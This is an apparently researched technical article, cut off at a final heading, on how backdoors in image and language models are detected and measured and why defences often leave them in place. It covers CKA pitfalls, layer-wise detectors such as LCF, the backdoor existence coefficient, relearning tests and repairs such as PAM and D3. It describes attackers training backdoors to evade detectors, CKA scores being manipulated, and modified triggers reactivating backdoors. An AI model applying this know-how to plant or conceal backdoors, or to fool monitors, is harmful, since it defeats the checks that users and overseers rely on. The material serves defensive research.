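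Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. For a backdoor profile, these statistics should come from clean inputs, because centring the triggered states on their own mean would remove any shift common to all of them. The trigger-activated change is a difference between two states, so a constant component cancels out, but a dimension that varies a lot between inputs can still dominate it.

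### Linear CKA

Cosine similarity also requires the two vectors to use the same axes. Two separately trained models may represent the same information in different directions or with vectors of different lengths. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, therefore proposed comparing networks by CKA, which measures whether both treat the same inputs as similar. Its usual linear form is

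CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

X has one row per input and one column for each number in the hidden state. Y holds the second set of states for the same inputs, in the same order. Before using the formula, the researcher centres both matrices by subtracting each column's mean from its entries. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Suppose four inputs have the states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one model. Three possible second models show what CKA ignores and what it detects:

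- **Rotation by 90 degrees:** the states become (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). CKA is 8 / (√8 × √8) = 1, although each state is perpendicular to its counterpart.
- **Doubling every number:** CKA is again 1.
- **Tripling only the first number:** the states become (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). CKA is 40 / (√8 × √328) = 0.78.

CKA ignores rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, but it responds to stretching in one direction. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity. They proved that a measure ignoring every reversible linear change cannot tell sets of hidden states apart when each state has at least as many numbers as there are inputs, for example 768 numbers per state and 500 inputs.

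### What centring hides

Because CKA centres the states, it does not detect a shift that is the same for every triggered input. If the trigger adds the vector s to every state, it also adds s to their mean, so subtracting the mean removes s. In the two-layer toy model of film reviews, the clean states at layer 2 are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the triggered states are (−1, 3) and (1, 3). After centring, both sets are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so CKA is 1 even though the attack succeeds on every negative review. Real triggers can come close to this pattern. In the BEEAR plots, the trigger moved the hidden states of all prompts in roughly the same direction.

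One remedy is to compare two models on a set that contains both clean and triggered inputs. Suppose a benign model keeps the second number at 0 for all four reviews, while the backdoored model's centred states are (−1, −1.5), (1, −1.5), (−1, 1.5) and (1, 1.5). CKA between the two models is 16 / (4 × √97) = 0.41, so the shift is visible. If the trigger moved the states by 10 instead of 3, the score would fall to 0.04.

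CKA has a different problem when a backdoor sends all triggered inputs to one vector, as POR and NeuBA aim to do. If the hidden states match exactly, centring leaves only zeros and the formula gives 0/0. In practice, tiny differences remain, and they alone determine the score because CKA ignores scale.

CKA can be either 1 or 0 when the triggered states are all nearly identical. With the four clean states from the rotation example, CKA between the clean and triggered states is 1 if each triggered state is a fixed vector v plus a thousandth of its clean state. If the triggered states instead differ from v by (0.001, 0), (0.001, 0), (−0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0), CKA is 0. The classification head receives almost exactly v in both cases. A researcher can detect this near-identity by also reporting how widely the triggered states spread around their mean.

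According to a derivation in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), adding strong unrelated noise in many dimensions can also reduce CKA between otherwise identical sets to roughly √(k/n), where k is the number of shared dimensions and n is the number of inputs. With 10 shared dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1.

### How far a CKA score can be trusted

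Moving only part of the data, as a trigger does in a mixed set, is the case that Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed. They compared a centred set of states with a copy in which some states had moved in one direction. As the distance grows, CKA approaches

limit = ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of the unmoved states‖² / (mean squared length of all states) × √D

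Here ρ is the share of states that stay in place, and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the states vary. In the toy example, the unmoved states average zero, so the limit is zero.

Such a shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to it. A low CKA score therefore doesn't prove that a backdoor still works. In the toy model, a head that doesn't use the second number stops the attack but leaves the score at 0.41.

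Davari and colleagues showed this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the last hidden states of one class without crossing class boundaries. CKA quickly fell towards zero, although one linear classifier could still label more than 90% of both the original and the moved states correctly. Moving the hidden state of one picture out of 10,000 could also lower the score sharply, but only if it moved very far.

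A high CKA score can also be misleading. At the early layers, a properly trained classifier had high CKA with both an untrained network and one trained on random labels, even though the networks' filters (the small patterns they respond to) were very different.

In a third experiment, Davari and colleagues trained the classifier to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs. They raised or lowered the similarity between all its layers, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. They could also make the grid of scores look like a carrot or a Christmas tree. Training raised the similarity between layers by moving a group of pictures from one class away from the rest. They advise using several measures, and urge particular caution with public pre-trained models whose training outsiders cannot check, a category that includes backdoored models from unknown suppliers.

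Later evidence supports the warning for language models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes training language models to have low CKA with each other, which lowered the score but left their predictions very similar. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) cites work in which Procrustes distance generally tracked changes in behaviour better than CKA. Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of states remain after the best possible rotation.

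Scores close to 1 need careful interpretation because CKA responds weakly to small changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives an upper bound on the drop in CKA that, for small changes, grows with the square of the change. In an example from *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses features of the attention step rather than hidden states, a model made by merging Llama-2-7B with others had a CKA of 0.9992 with the original, even though their tables of similarities between inputs differed by 5.6%. A defended model is also closely related to the undefended one, so a high score between them is likely whether or not the defence worked.

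### Too few inputs inflate the score

Ordinary CKA is also too high when there are few inputs. For two unrelated sets of random vectors that vary equally in all d dimensions, the expected score with n inputs is about

d / (n + d)

With BERT's 768 dimensions, the chance level of CKA is 0.88 for 100 inputs and 0.07 for 10,000. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and 200 inputs, it is 0.95. Real hidden states vary mostly in fewer dimensions, so their chance level is usually lower, but a CKA of 0.9 from a small test set could still be weak evidence of similarity.

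In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to hidden states, or mixing up which input each state belongs to, even raised the CKA score, so the paper uses a debiased version. This version ranges from −1 to 1 and removes the bias from small samples, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains. More data also helps. For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images.

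Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction for any metric. They repeatedly shuffle the rows of Y, so that each state is paired with the wrong input, and recompute the score each time. They then set a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero and rescale so that the maximum is still 1.

Their method also corrects for choosing the highest-scoring pair of layers after seeing the results. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above their average. They therefore take the highest score from each shuffled run too. In their tests, this calibration largely removed an apparent trend for larger models to become more alike by CKA and related measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) later adopted the same procedure.

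Shuffling tests whether two sets of states are related at all. A defended model's states are almost certainly related to those of its undefended version, so shuffling corrects the low end of the similarity scale but can't show whether a drop from 0.99 to 0.97 matters.

### The critical layer in image classifiers

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, used layer profiles to find where triggered pictures differ most from clean ones. They tested six attacks on two image classifiers, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, with CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of clean pictures from the attacker's target class to get the class's centre. They then measured the cosine similarity between this centre and the hidden states of other clean pictures from that class and of triggered pictures.

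In the second half of the network, clean pictures moved towards the centre first and triggered pictures followed some layers later. Jebreel and colleagues call the layer where the gap was widest the critical layer. It was near the end of the network, but it was not always the layer that many detectors use, the last one before the classification layers. For the BadNets patch on MobileNetV2 with traffic signs, clean and triggered pictures had become similar by that last layer. Activation Clustering, a detector that relies on that layer, caught 99.5% of BadNets pictures on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 but only 0.3% on the traffic signs with MobileNetV2.

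A defender can estimate the critical layer from clean pictures alone by finding the layer in the second half of the network where their similarity to the centre rises most. The defender then adds up each picture's similarities at this layer and the two before it, and flags pictures whose total is unusually low.

Suppose clean pictures have average similarities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.85 at layers 13 to 17. The largest rise is at layer 16, so the detector uses layers 14 to 16, where the average total is 1.80. Jebreel and colleagues set the cut-off at 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so if the standard deviation is 0.10, the detector flags any picture whose total is below 1.55.

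The detector caught 98.1% of triggered pictures on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 1.3%, and all of them on the traffic signs, with a false alarm rate of 5.9%. A 2024 summary, *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)*, describes an attacker who trains the model to reduce the angles between triggered and clean pictures at each layer. This made detection only slightly worse, and it reduced accuracy on clean pictures so much that a user would probably reject the model.

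These profiles work better for detection than for measuring the trigger's own effect. If the target class is "cat", the comparison is between clean cats and triggered dogs, so part of the gap comes from the difference between cats and dogs. Comparing each dog with and without the trigger would isolate the trigger's effect.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Three of CROW's four developers built Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), a detector for language models based on how hidden states change from each layer to the next. They introduced it in April 2026 in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. LCF checks each prompt before the model starts to answer. The defender needs 200 clean examples and access to the hidden states, but doesn't need a clean model or knowledge of the trigger.

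LCF takes the last token of the prompt and computes the difference between consecutive layers:

δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

It then measures how unusual this difference is, using the mean μₗ and standard deviation σₗ of each dimension over the clean examples:

sₗ = ‖ (δₗ − μₗ) / σₗ ‖

LCF, like DUP's detector, gives more weight to deviations in dimensions that hardly vary on clean inputs, where the developers found the clearest signs of an attack. Raw cosine and CKA give these dimensions little weight, so a profile based on either could miss a shift that LCF detects.

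LCF converts each layer's score to a z-score and combines the z-scores of all layers into a single distance:

D = √( (z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄) )

Here z̄ is the clean average, and P is the inverse of a matrix that describes how the layers' scores vary together. Since 200 examples give a poor estimate of this matrix for up to 48 layers, LCF uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. LCF sets the alarm threshold so that about 10% of clean examples should exceed it. To do this, it scores each clean example using an estimate made without that example.

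The developers tested LCF on four models, each with 14 backdoors that cause negative replies or refusals. The table compares LCF with a version that uses only the third-to-last layer. The AUC columns show how well single layers in each third of the network separate clean from triggered inputs; an AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of triggered inputs that get past the detector.

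| Model | AUC, early layers | AUC, middle layers | AUC, late layers | ASR, one layer | ASR, all layers | False alarms, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 81% | 82% | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 79% | 89% | 14.2% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 83% | 96% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 72% | 87% | 8.2% | 6.8% | 15.6% |

Late layers separate the inputs best on average, but the best single layer ranged from layer 3 to layer 45, depending on the model and the attack. In FIRE's tests on image models, the best layer also depended on the attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, one refusal backdoor got past the single-layer version on 70% of triggered inputs but never past the full detector. But combining all layers can dilute a strong local signal. For a refusal backdoor in Llama-3, the attack success rate was 0.5% with one layer and 30% with all of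 them.

One backdoor accounts for much of the ASR in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B, where about 77% of its triggered inputs got past LCF. The developers exclude these two cases from their headline averages because the models also showed the attacker's behaviour on clean inputs, which a user would have a good chance of noticing without a detector. Excluding them leaves averages of 4.2% and 1.3%.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem, as they are for DUP, because a 15% rate means 150 false alarms for every 1,000 clean prompts. The clean examples must also resemble the prompts the model will receive. Ordinary instructions did not work as a standard for judging emails or questions about code.

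An attacker who trains the backdoor hard enough to keep D low can sometimes evade even the full detector. In Llama-3, the VPI attack trained this way evaded it on 76.5% of triggered inputs, and two other attacks did so on 16.5% and 4%.

Unusual jumps between layers can also occur without a backdoor. In models that had no backdoor, LCF flagged 92% to 100% of prompts from one family of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). It also flagged plain harmful requests, at rates from 27% in Llama-3 to 92% in Qwen2.5-14B. These extra alarms may be welcome in a monitor, but in a study of a backdoor they mean that a jump on triggered inputs could have another cause.

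Smoothing the layers may not remove the backdoor, even when a jump is visible. In the same tests, CROW left an average ASR of 74% in Qwen2.5-7B and 99.9% in Gemma-2-9B.

### Controls for a convincing profile

A layer-by-layer similarity profile offered as evidence for a defence needs to be compared with other profiles, starting with that of the undefended model. If the metric shows no difference between clean and triggered inputs while the backdoor works, it can't show that a defence has removed the backdoor. The backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), a CKA score averaged across layers, builds on this comparison with the original backdoor.

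Comparing two benign models fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds shows how much ordinary training varies. In tests by Wang, Liang and colleagues, CKA between clean image classifiers fell to 0.872 by the last stage, so a similar score between a defended and a benign model would not point to a remaining backdoor. This comparison also depends on the metric. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that widely used measures give conflicting results on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights are alike.

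In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the papers report too little about results under benign conditions.

As a control, replacing the trigger with a harmless word shows how much any insertion moves the hidden states. The word should match the trigger in length, rarity and position, since a common word at the start of a prompt may have much less effect than a rare string at the end. For a trigger based on style or sentence structure, the equivalent control is a style or structure that the attacker did not use. *The System Prompt Illusion* makes a related comparison by measuring CKA at each layer with and without an ordinary system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation.

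When a profile measures how similar hidden states are to an attack vector, their similarity to a random direction shows how much to expect by chance. Sampling that direction uniformly from all possible directions makes the test too easy, because hidden states cluster in a narrow region and have almost no similarity to most directions. A fairer baseline is a typical clean hidden state, or the difference between two of them if the attack vector is itself a difference.

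Suppose a researcher inserts a word into the same prompts and measures how far it moves the standardised hidden states at one layer.

| Model | Inserted word | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | trigger | 0.60 |
| Defended | trigger | 0.25 |
| Defended | harmless word | 0.11 |
| Benign, first seed | trigger | 0.10 |
| Benign, second seed | trigger | 0.12 |

The defence more than halves the trigger's shift at this layer, from 0.60 to 0.25, but comparing it only with the undefended model doesn't show how much shift is normal. The benign models and the harmless word suggest that about 0.11 is normal. The trigger's excess shift therefore fell from 0.60 − 0.11 = 0.49 to 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14, so about 29% of the excess remains.

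## Does a low attack success rate mean that the backdoor has left the hidden layers?

A defence can stop the original trigger from working while the model's hidden layers still respond to it much as before. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) introduced the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) to measure how much of that response remains. In its tests on image classifiers, some defences cut the attack success rate (ASR) to almost zero but left a high BEC.

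### How the backdoor existence coefficient works

Computing the BEC requires a backdoored model, the same model after a defence, a clean model and a set of triggered pictures. It takes three steps:

1. At each layer, find the channels with the largest trigger-activated change in the backdoored model, and use the same channels in all three models.
2. Run the triggered pictures through the models and use CKA to compare those channels in the defended and backdoored models. Do the same for the clean and backdoored models.
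3. Rescale each layer's result so that the backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model scores 0, then average over the layers.

BEC = (1/N) Σₗ (Dₗ − Cₗ) / (1 − Cₗ)

Here Dₗ is the CKA between the defended and backdoored models at layer l, Cₗ is the CKA between the clean and backdoored models, and N is the number of layers. If Dₗ is 0.9 and Cₗ is 0.6, layer l scores 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

Zhu, Liang and Wu scored six defences. Feature Shift Tuning (FST) had a notably high BEC, while SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU had relatively low ones. The researchers suggest that FST blocks the backdoor mainly by resetting layers near the output. The training in SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU resembles adversarial training, which teaches a model to respond correctly to inputs altered to fool it.

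### Modified triggers restore much of the attack

Zhu, Liang and Wu tested whether an attacker could use what remains of the backdoor, because a high BEC doesn't show this. They made small changes to the original triggers and measured the ASR again, first with full access to the defended model and then with access only to its outputs. The table gives averages over seven attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, for the four defences that had worked well against the original triggers.

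| Defence | Original trigger | Modified trigger, full access | Modified trigger, outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

Triggers modified on other defended models also worked, with an average ASR of 80.6% against SAU and 70.3% against FST. In CLIP models repaired with CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning defence, modified triggers raised the average ASR from 26.8% to 80.5%.

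Small, carefully chosen changes can fool almost any image classifier, so these figures alone don't prove that the backdoor survived. Zhu, Liang and Wu therefore attacked clean models in the same way. The next table compares the ASR in clean models with the average ASR across defended models.

| Model and data | Clean, full access | Defended, full access | Clean, outputs only | Defended, outputs only |
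|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the setting of the main results, the attack worked almost as well on models that had never had a backdoor. So only about 9 points of the ASR with full access, and 3 points with outputs only, can count as evidence of a surviving backdoor. The evidence is much stronger on TinyImageNet, where the corresponding figures are 31 and 27 points.

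For most attacks, defended models with a higher BEC were also easier to attack again. That might mean the BEC measures a part of the backdoor that attackers can still use. But each correlation rests on only six defences, and adversarial training could also explain it. It makes a model harder to fool with small changes in general, and it may also change the hidden layers enough to lower the BEC.

### Purified models relearn the backdoor quickly

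Relearning separates clean models from defended ones more sharply. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained both clean models and "purified" ones (backdoored models after a defence) for five rounds on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Between one and ten of these pictures carried the trigger and the attacker's label. If a defence had removed the backdoor, the purified model should learn it no faster than a clean one.

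The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of ResNet-18 models after this training. Before the training, the ASR was below 6% in every case. The SSBA attack gives each picture its own faint trigger, and LC is a clean-label attack. The ANP defence prunes suspicious neurons, and the BTI defence recovers a trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

| Model | BadNets, 5 pictures | Blended, 1 picture | SSBA, 10 pictures | LC, 2 pictures |
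|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| Exact purification | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Exact purification means fine-tuning on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, but the result shows that a repaired model can be about as slow to relearn a backdoor as a clean one.

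Min, Qin and colleagues warn that if the test used ten pictures poisoned with BadNets instead of five, clean models would start to learn the backdoor too, and the test could no longer distinguish them from models that had been backdoored. The difference was also less consistent in larger models. In a ResNet-50, relearning raised the ASR for BadNets to only 17.9% after I-BAU, compared with 85.1% after FST.

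An attacker usually can't retrain a model that someone else is running, so Min, Qin and colleagues also looked for small changes to triggered pictures that would have the same effect as relearning. These changes raised the ASR in purified models by 66 points on average but had little effect on clean models. They also rarely worked on pictures without the original trigger, so they seem to depend on the old backdoor rather than just fooling the classifier. The low success on clean models is partly by design, because the method penalised changes that fooled an exactly purified model. Without that penalty, the changes worked on clean models too.

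### Too little movement away from the backdoored weights

To find out why exact purification lasts, Min, Qin and colleagues mixed the weights of each purified model with those of the backdoored model it came from:

W(t) = (1 − t) W_backdoored + t W_purified

The mixture is the purified model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. For the ordinary defences, the ASR rose above 20% when t was below 0.5. For exact purification, it stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. Min, Qin and colleagues concluded that most defences leave the model too close to the backdoored weights, so a little training on poisoned data can move it back.

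A simplified example shows how a backdoor can stop working but remain easy to restore. Let w be a model's distance from the backdoored weights, and suppose the backdoor works whenever w is below 3. Let the loss on triggered pictures be 3 − w when w is below 3 and zero otherwise. Training stops at w = 3 because the loss is zero there. Any decrease in w, however small, then restores the backdoor.

Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), measures the loss at a point slightly closer to the backdoored weights W₀:

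L = loss of the model with weights W + ρ (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

PAM computes the gradient at this point but uses it to update W. It trains on clean pictures and pictures with a trigger recovered by BTI, all with correct labels. In the example, with ρ = 0.5, the loss reaches zero only when w − 0.5 = 3, so training continues until w = 3.5.

In the ResNet-18 models from the table, the ASR after relearning was 2.7% to 8.3% with PAM and 69% to 100% with BTI's own repair, which relies on the same kind of recovered trigger. This comparison supports the diagnosis better than the mixtures do, because exact purification uses the true trigger and so may differ from the other defences in the direction of its movement as well as the distance.

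PAM lowered average clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 68.2% on TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, the ASR after relearning averaged 7.5%. Min, Qin and colleagues used a ρ of 0.5 for some CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for others. A defender who doesn't know the attack would have to follow their suggestion and choose ρ by watching clean accuracy.

### Two defences that move the final layer

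Four of the five researchers behind PAM introduced FST in 2023. It also moves a model away from its compromised weights, but mainly in the final layer. FST resets the final layer's weights w, then fine-tunes the whole model with a penalty on w · w₀, where w₀ is the layer's old weights, while keeping the length of w fixed.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, arrived at a similar method by studying ordinary fine-tuning. They extended the straight line from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned ones beyond its end. The ASR fell substantially, while the loss on clean pictures hardly changed. Their defence, D3, therefore maximises distance as long as clean performance stays acceptable:

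L = −‖w − w₀‖ + λ max(0, L_clean − ε)

With the default ε of 0.1, the clean loss has no effect until it rises above 0.1. D3 also constrains the length of w, because otherwise it could increase the distance by scaling up all the weights, which wouldn't change which class scores highest. By default, w contains the weights of the linear layers, and a ResNet-18 has only one, the final classification layer.

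The two defences push this layer in much the same direction, because

‖w − w₀‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖w₀‖² − 2 w · w₀

If both lengths are fixed, a greater distance means a smaller dot product. Suppose w₀ is (3, 4). Moving w from (4, 3) to (−4, 3) reduces the dot product from 24 to 0 and increases the squared distance from 2 to 50.

On CIFAR-10, D3 cut the ASR of the Blended attack from 99.9% to 0.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it only to 96.1%. D3 lowered clean accuracy by about one point, to 92.3%. Wei, Liu and Zha also tested an attacker who trains the backdoor to resist small weight changes. At the strongest setting, Blended's ASR was 91.9% after FT-SAM and 2.7% after D3.

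In the ResNet-18 relearning test, FST had reduced the ASR to below 1% for all four attacks, yet its models relearned each backdoor to an ASR of at least 85%. A low ASR therefore doesn't show that the backdoor has left the hidden layers. When FST turns the final layer, the last hidden states for clean pictures must change too, or the model would mislabel them. Earlier layers can keep detecting the trigger, which would explain FST's high BEC. D3's distance term also acts on the final layer, so D3 needs a relearning test before anyone can credit it with more than a low ASR.

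Distance between weights is also an unreliable measure of change. Swapping two hidden channels along with all their connections may move the weights a long way without changing the outputs. Wei, Liu and Zha argue that the loss on the attacker's task grows with the square of the distance from the backdoored weights. But their argument allows directions in which the loss does not grow, and moving the weights in those directions would leave the backdoor working. PAM checks its progress on pictures with a recovered trigger, which should help it avoid such directions if the trigger is accurate.

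### The 2026 test of complete unlearning

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the BEC and relearning on the same defences in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, a paper for the security conference CCS. They define complete unlearning as giving the same outputs as a clean model on both clean and triggered inputs. In the two-layer toy model of film reviews, a head that ignores the trigger's number meets this definition without changing any hidden state, so it is useful that they also looked inside the models they tested.

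The BI-BAU defence searches for changes to clean pictures that fool the original backdoored model but preserve their normal content. It then trains the model to label the changed pictures correctly. Penalties during training discourage changes to weights that are important for clean pictures and encourage changes to those important for the backdoor.

They compute the BEC from only the last ten convolutional layers of a ResNet-18, because early layers are noisier. Raw values can fall below zero, so they convert them to a score between 0 and 1:

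score = 1 / (1 + exp(−4 (BEC − 0.5)))

A clean model has a raw BEC of 0 and therefore a score of 0.12, while the backdoored model scores 0.88. Zhu, Wei and colleagues treat scores closer to zero as better, but a defence meant to make a model resemble a clean one should aim for 0.12. BI-BAU's score of 0.014 for one attack corresponds to a raw BEC of about −0.56. This means its model is less like the backdoored one than a clean model is, but not that it is cleaner than a clean model.

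The results for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 show that the BEC and relearning can disagree completely.

| Defence | BEC score | ASR | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.62 | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| SAU | 0.17 | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| BTI | 0.16 | 5.4% | 88.6% |
| BI-BAU | 0.15 | 2.7% | 3.6% |

ANP left the largest trace of the backdoor inside the model, as measured by BEC, but its model barely relearned the backdoor. SAU's model relearned the backdoor almost fully, although its BEC was close to that of a clean model. Across all seven attacks with a BEC result, SAU scored between 0.04 and 0.18, and its models relearned the backdoors to between 45% and 97%.

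Over ten attacks, the average ASR after relearning was 12.5% for BI-BAU, 45.2% for PAM, 51.4% for ANP and 77.7% for SAU, compared with 10.0% for fine-tuning on the true triggers. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute PAM's weakness to BTI, which often fails to recover triggers whose features overlap with those of ordinary pictures. BI-BAU reduced clean accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%. It also used different settings for the harder attacks, which a defender could not choose without knowing the attack. With a vision transformer, relearning still restored the BadNets backdoor to an ASR of 55%.

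Relearning results also vary between studies. For BadNets, the attack success rate after relearning was 100% for ANP and 3.9% for PAM in the tests by Min, Qin and colleagues, but 3.6% for ANP and 58.1% for PAM here. Both studies used a ResNet-18 and five poisoned pictures, but different amounts of clean data. One test being harsher overall can't explain the disagreement, because ANP did better here and PAM did worse.

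For some attacks, the model relearned the backdoor even after training on the true trigger. With Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass, the ASR rose back to 70.8%. Either this training left some of the backdoor in place or any model learns such a trigger quickly. Retraining a clean model on the same pictures would show which explanation is right.

### What the BEC can miss

An average over layers can hide one layer where the backdoor is intact. In a 12-layer model, suppose one layer scores 1 and the other eleven score 0.1. The BEC is (1 + 1.1) / 12 = 0.175, which looks like a successful repair even though one layer still responds exactly as it did in the backdoored model. Later training might reconnect that layer to the output. Reporting every layer's score, or at least the highest, would reveal the intact layer.

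The rescaling also amplifies noise more in some layers than in others. In the ResNet-18 models that Wang, Liang and colleagues compared in the Lie Detector study, the CKA with a backdoor was 0.945 at the first stage and 0.427 at the last. With similar values in the BEC, a random change of 0.02 in the defended model's CKA would shift the first stage's score by 0.02 / 0.055 = 0.36 and the last stage's by 0.03. This supports the decision to leave out early layers, but the BEC would then miss any backdoor that survives there.

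A high BEC could also partly reflect a shared origin. The defended model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so a given channel probably has a similar role in both, but it may respond to something else in a clean model trained separately. The defended model would then resemble the backdoored one more closely even if the defence had removed everything related to the trigger. An exactly purified model would be a useful control because it has the same origin and researchers know that its training targeted the real trigger.

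The BEC compares models only on triggered pictures, and CKA ignores any shift that all those pictures share, so a defence could remove most of the displacement that causes the attack without lowering the BEC much. The hidden layers may also still respond to the trigger in a way the attack cannot use, as with the head that ignores the trigger's number. ANP's BadNets result is consistent with this, because pruning can cut a backdoor's connections while leaving many of its channels active.

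### Backdoors outside the part that a repair changes

A score covers only the layers that researchers include in it. EmbedX, the attack that BEEAR did little to stop, plants its backdoor in a language model's input vectors, before the first transformer layer. A BEC computed from later layers would reflect the backdoor's effects but not show where it is.

Ordinary fine-tuning may also leave these vectors unchanged. If the trigger token never occurs in the clean training data, its vector gets no gradient, unless the model also uses the input vectors to predict the next token. A defence that adapts only the later layers has to train them to ignore the altered vector, which stays in the model for the next user.

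World models present a similar problem. A world model turns an observation, such as a camera image, into an internal state and predicts how each possible action will change that state. A separate controller uses these predictions to choose an action. In *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026), the attacker alters only the world model. The trigger moves the internal state to a region where the attacker's chosen action appears best.

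The victims in these tests trained a new controller and a new reward predictor from scratch on clean data, and the backdoor still worked. In a simulated walking task, the controller scored 961 without the trigger and 42 with it. A controller built on a clean world model scored 940 with or without the trigger. Retraining the controller therefore doesn't remove the backdoor, which is in the world model. When Riaño and colleagues left out the attack's link between the trigger and the chosen internal state, the trigger had almost no effect. A repair for this version of the attack would therefore need to break that link in the world model's encoder.

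Moderate fine-tuning of the world model itself on clean data preserved normal control but did not remove the triggered failure. More aggressive training removed it, but only after substantially damaging normal control.

The repairs did make the trigger less effective at steering the controller towards the attacker's chosen action, so a score based on that action alone would have overstated their success. A trigger can badly damage performance without closely reproducing that action. In an undefended world model that the attacker prepared for walking and the victim used for running, the cosine similarity between the controller's action and the attacker's target was only 0.33, yet the trigger cut the running score from 445 to 40. For a robot, failing in a way the attacker didn't choose may be just as harmful.

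### How clean performance is scored

Clean accuracy can also mislead, partly because most papers compare a repaired model with the backdoored one, which may already be less accurate than a clean model. In one set of tests by Min, Qin and colleagues, the LC attack had lowered clean accuracy to 85.8%. PAM raised it to 91.1%, still below the 95.1% that a clean model reached.

Some papers combine clean accuracy and ASR into one number. Wei, Liu and Zha use the defence effectiveness rating:

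DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

The formula treats a rise in either ASR or clean accuracy as no change. Suppose the ASR starts at 100%. A defence that reduces it to 0 but lowers clean accuracy by 30 points scores (1 − 0.3 + 1) / 2 = 0.85. A defence that leaves the ASR at 30% without affecting clean accuracy also scores 0.85. The rating can't replace the two separate figures, because it can give the same score to a model that is much less useful and one that is still dangerous.

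Average accuracy can also hide the loss of a whole class. A defence could bring the ASR to zero by preventing the model from ever choosing the attacker's target class. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 equally common classes, this would reduce clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point, even though the model would misclassify every image in the target class. Defences that push a model away from the attacker's class are the most likely to cause this damage, and measuring accuracy for each class would reveal it.

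### Which test answers which doubt

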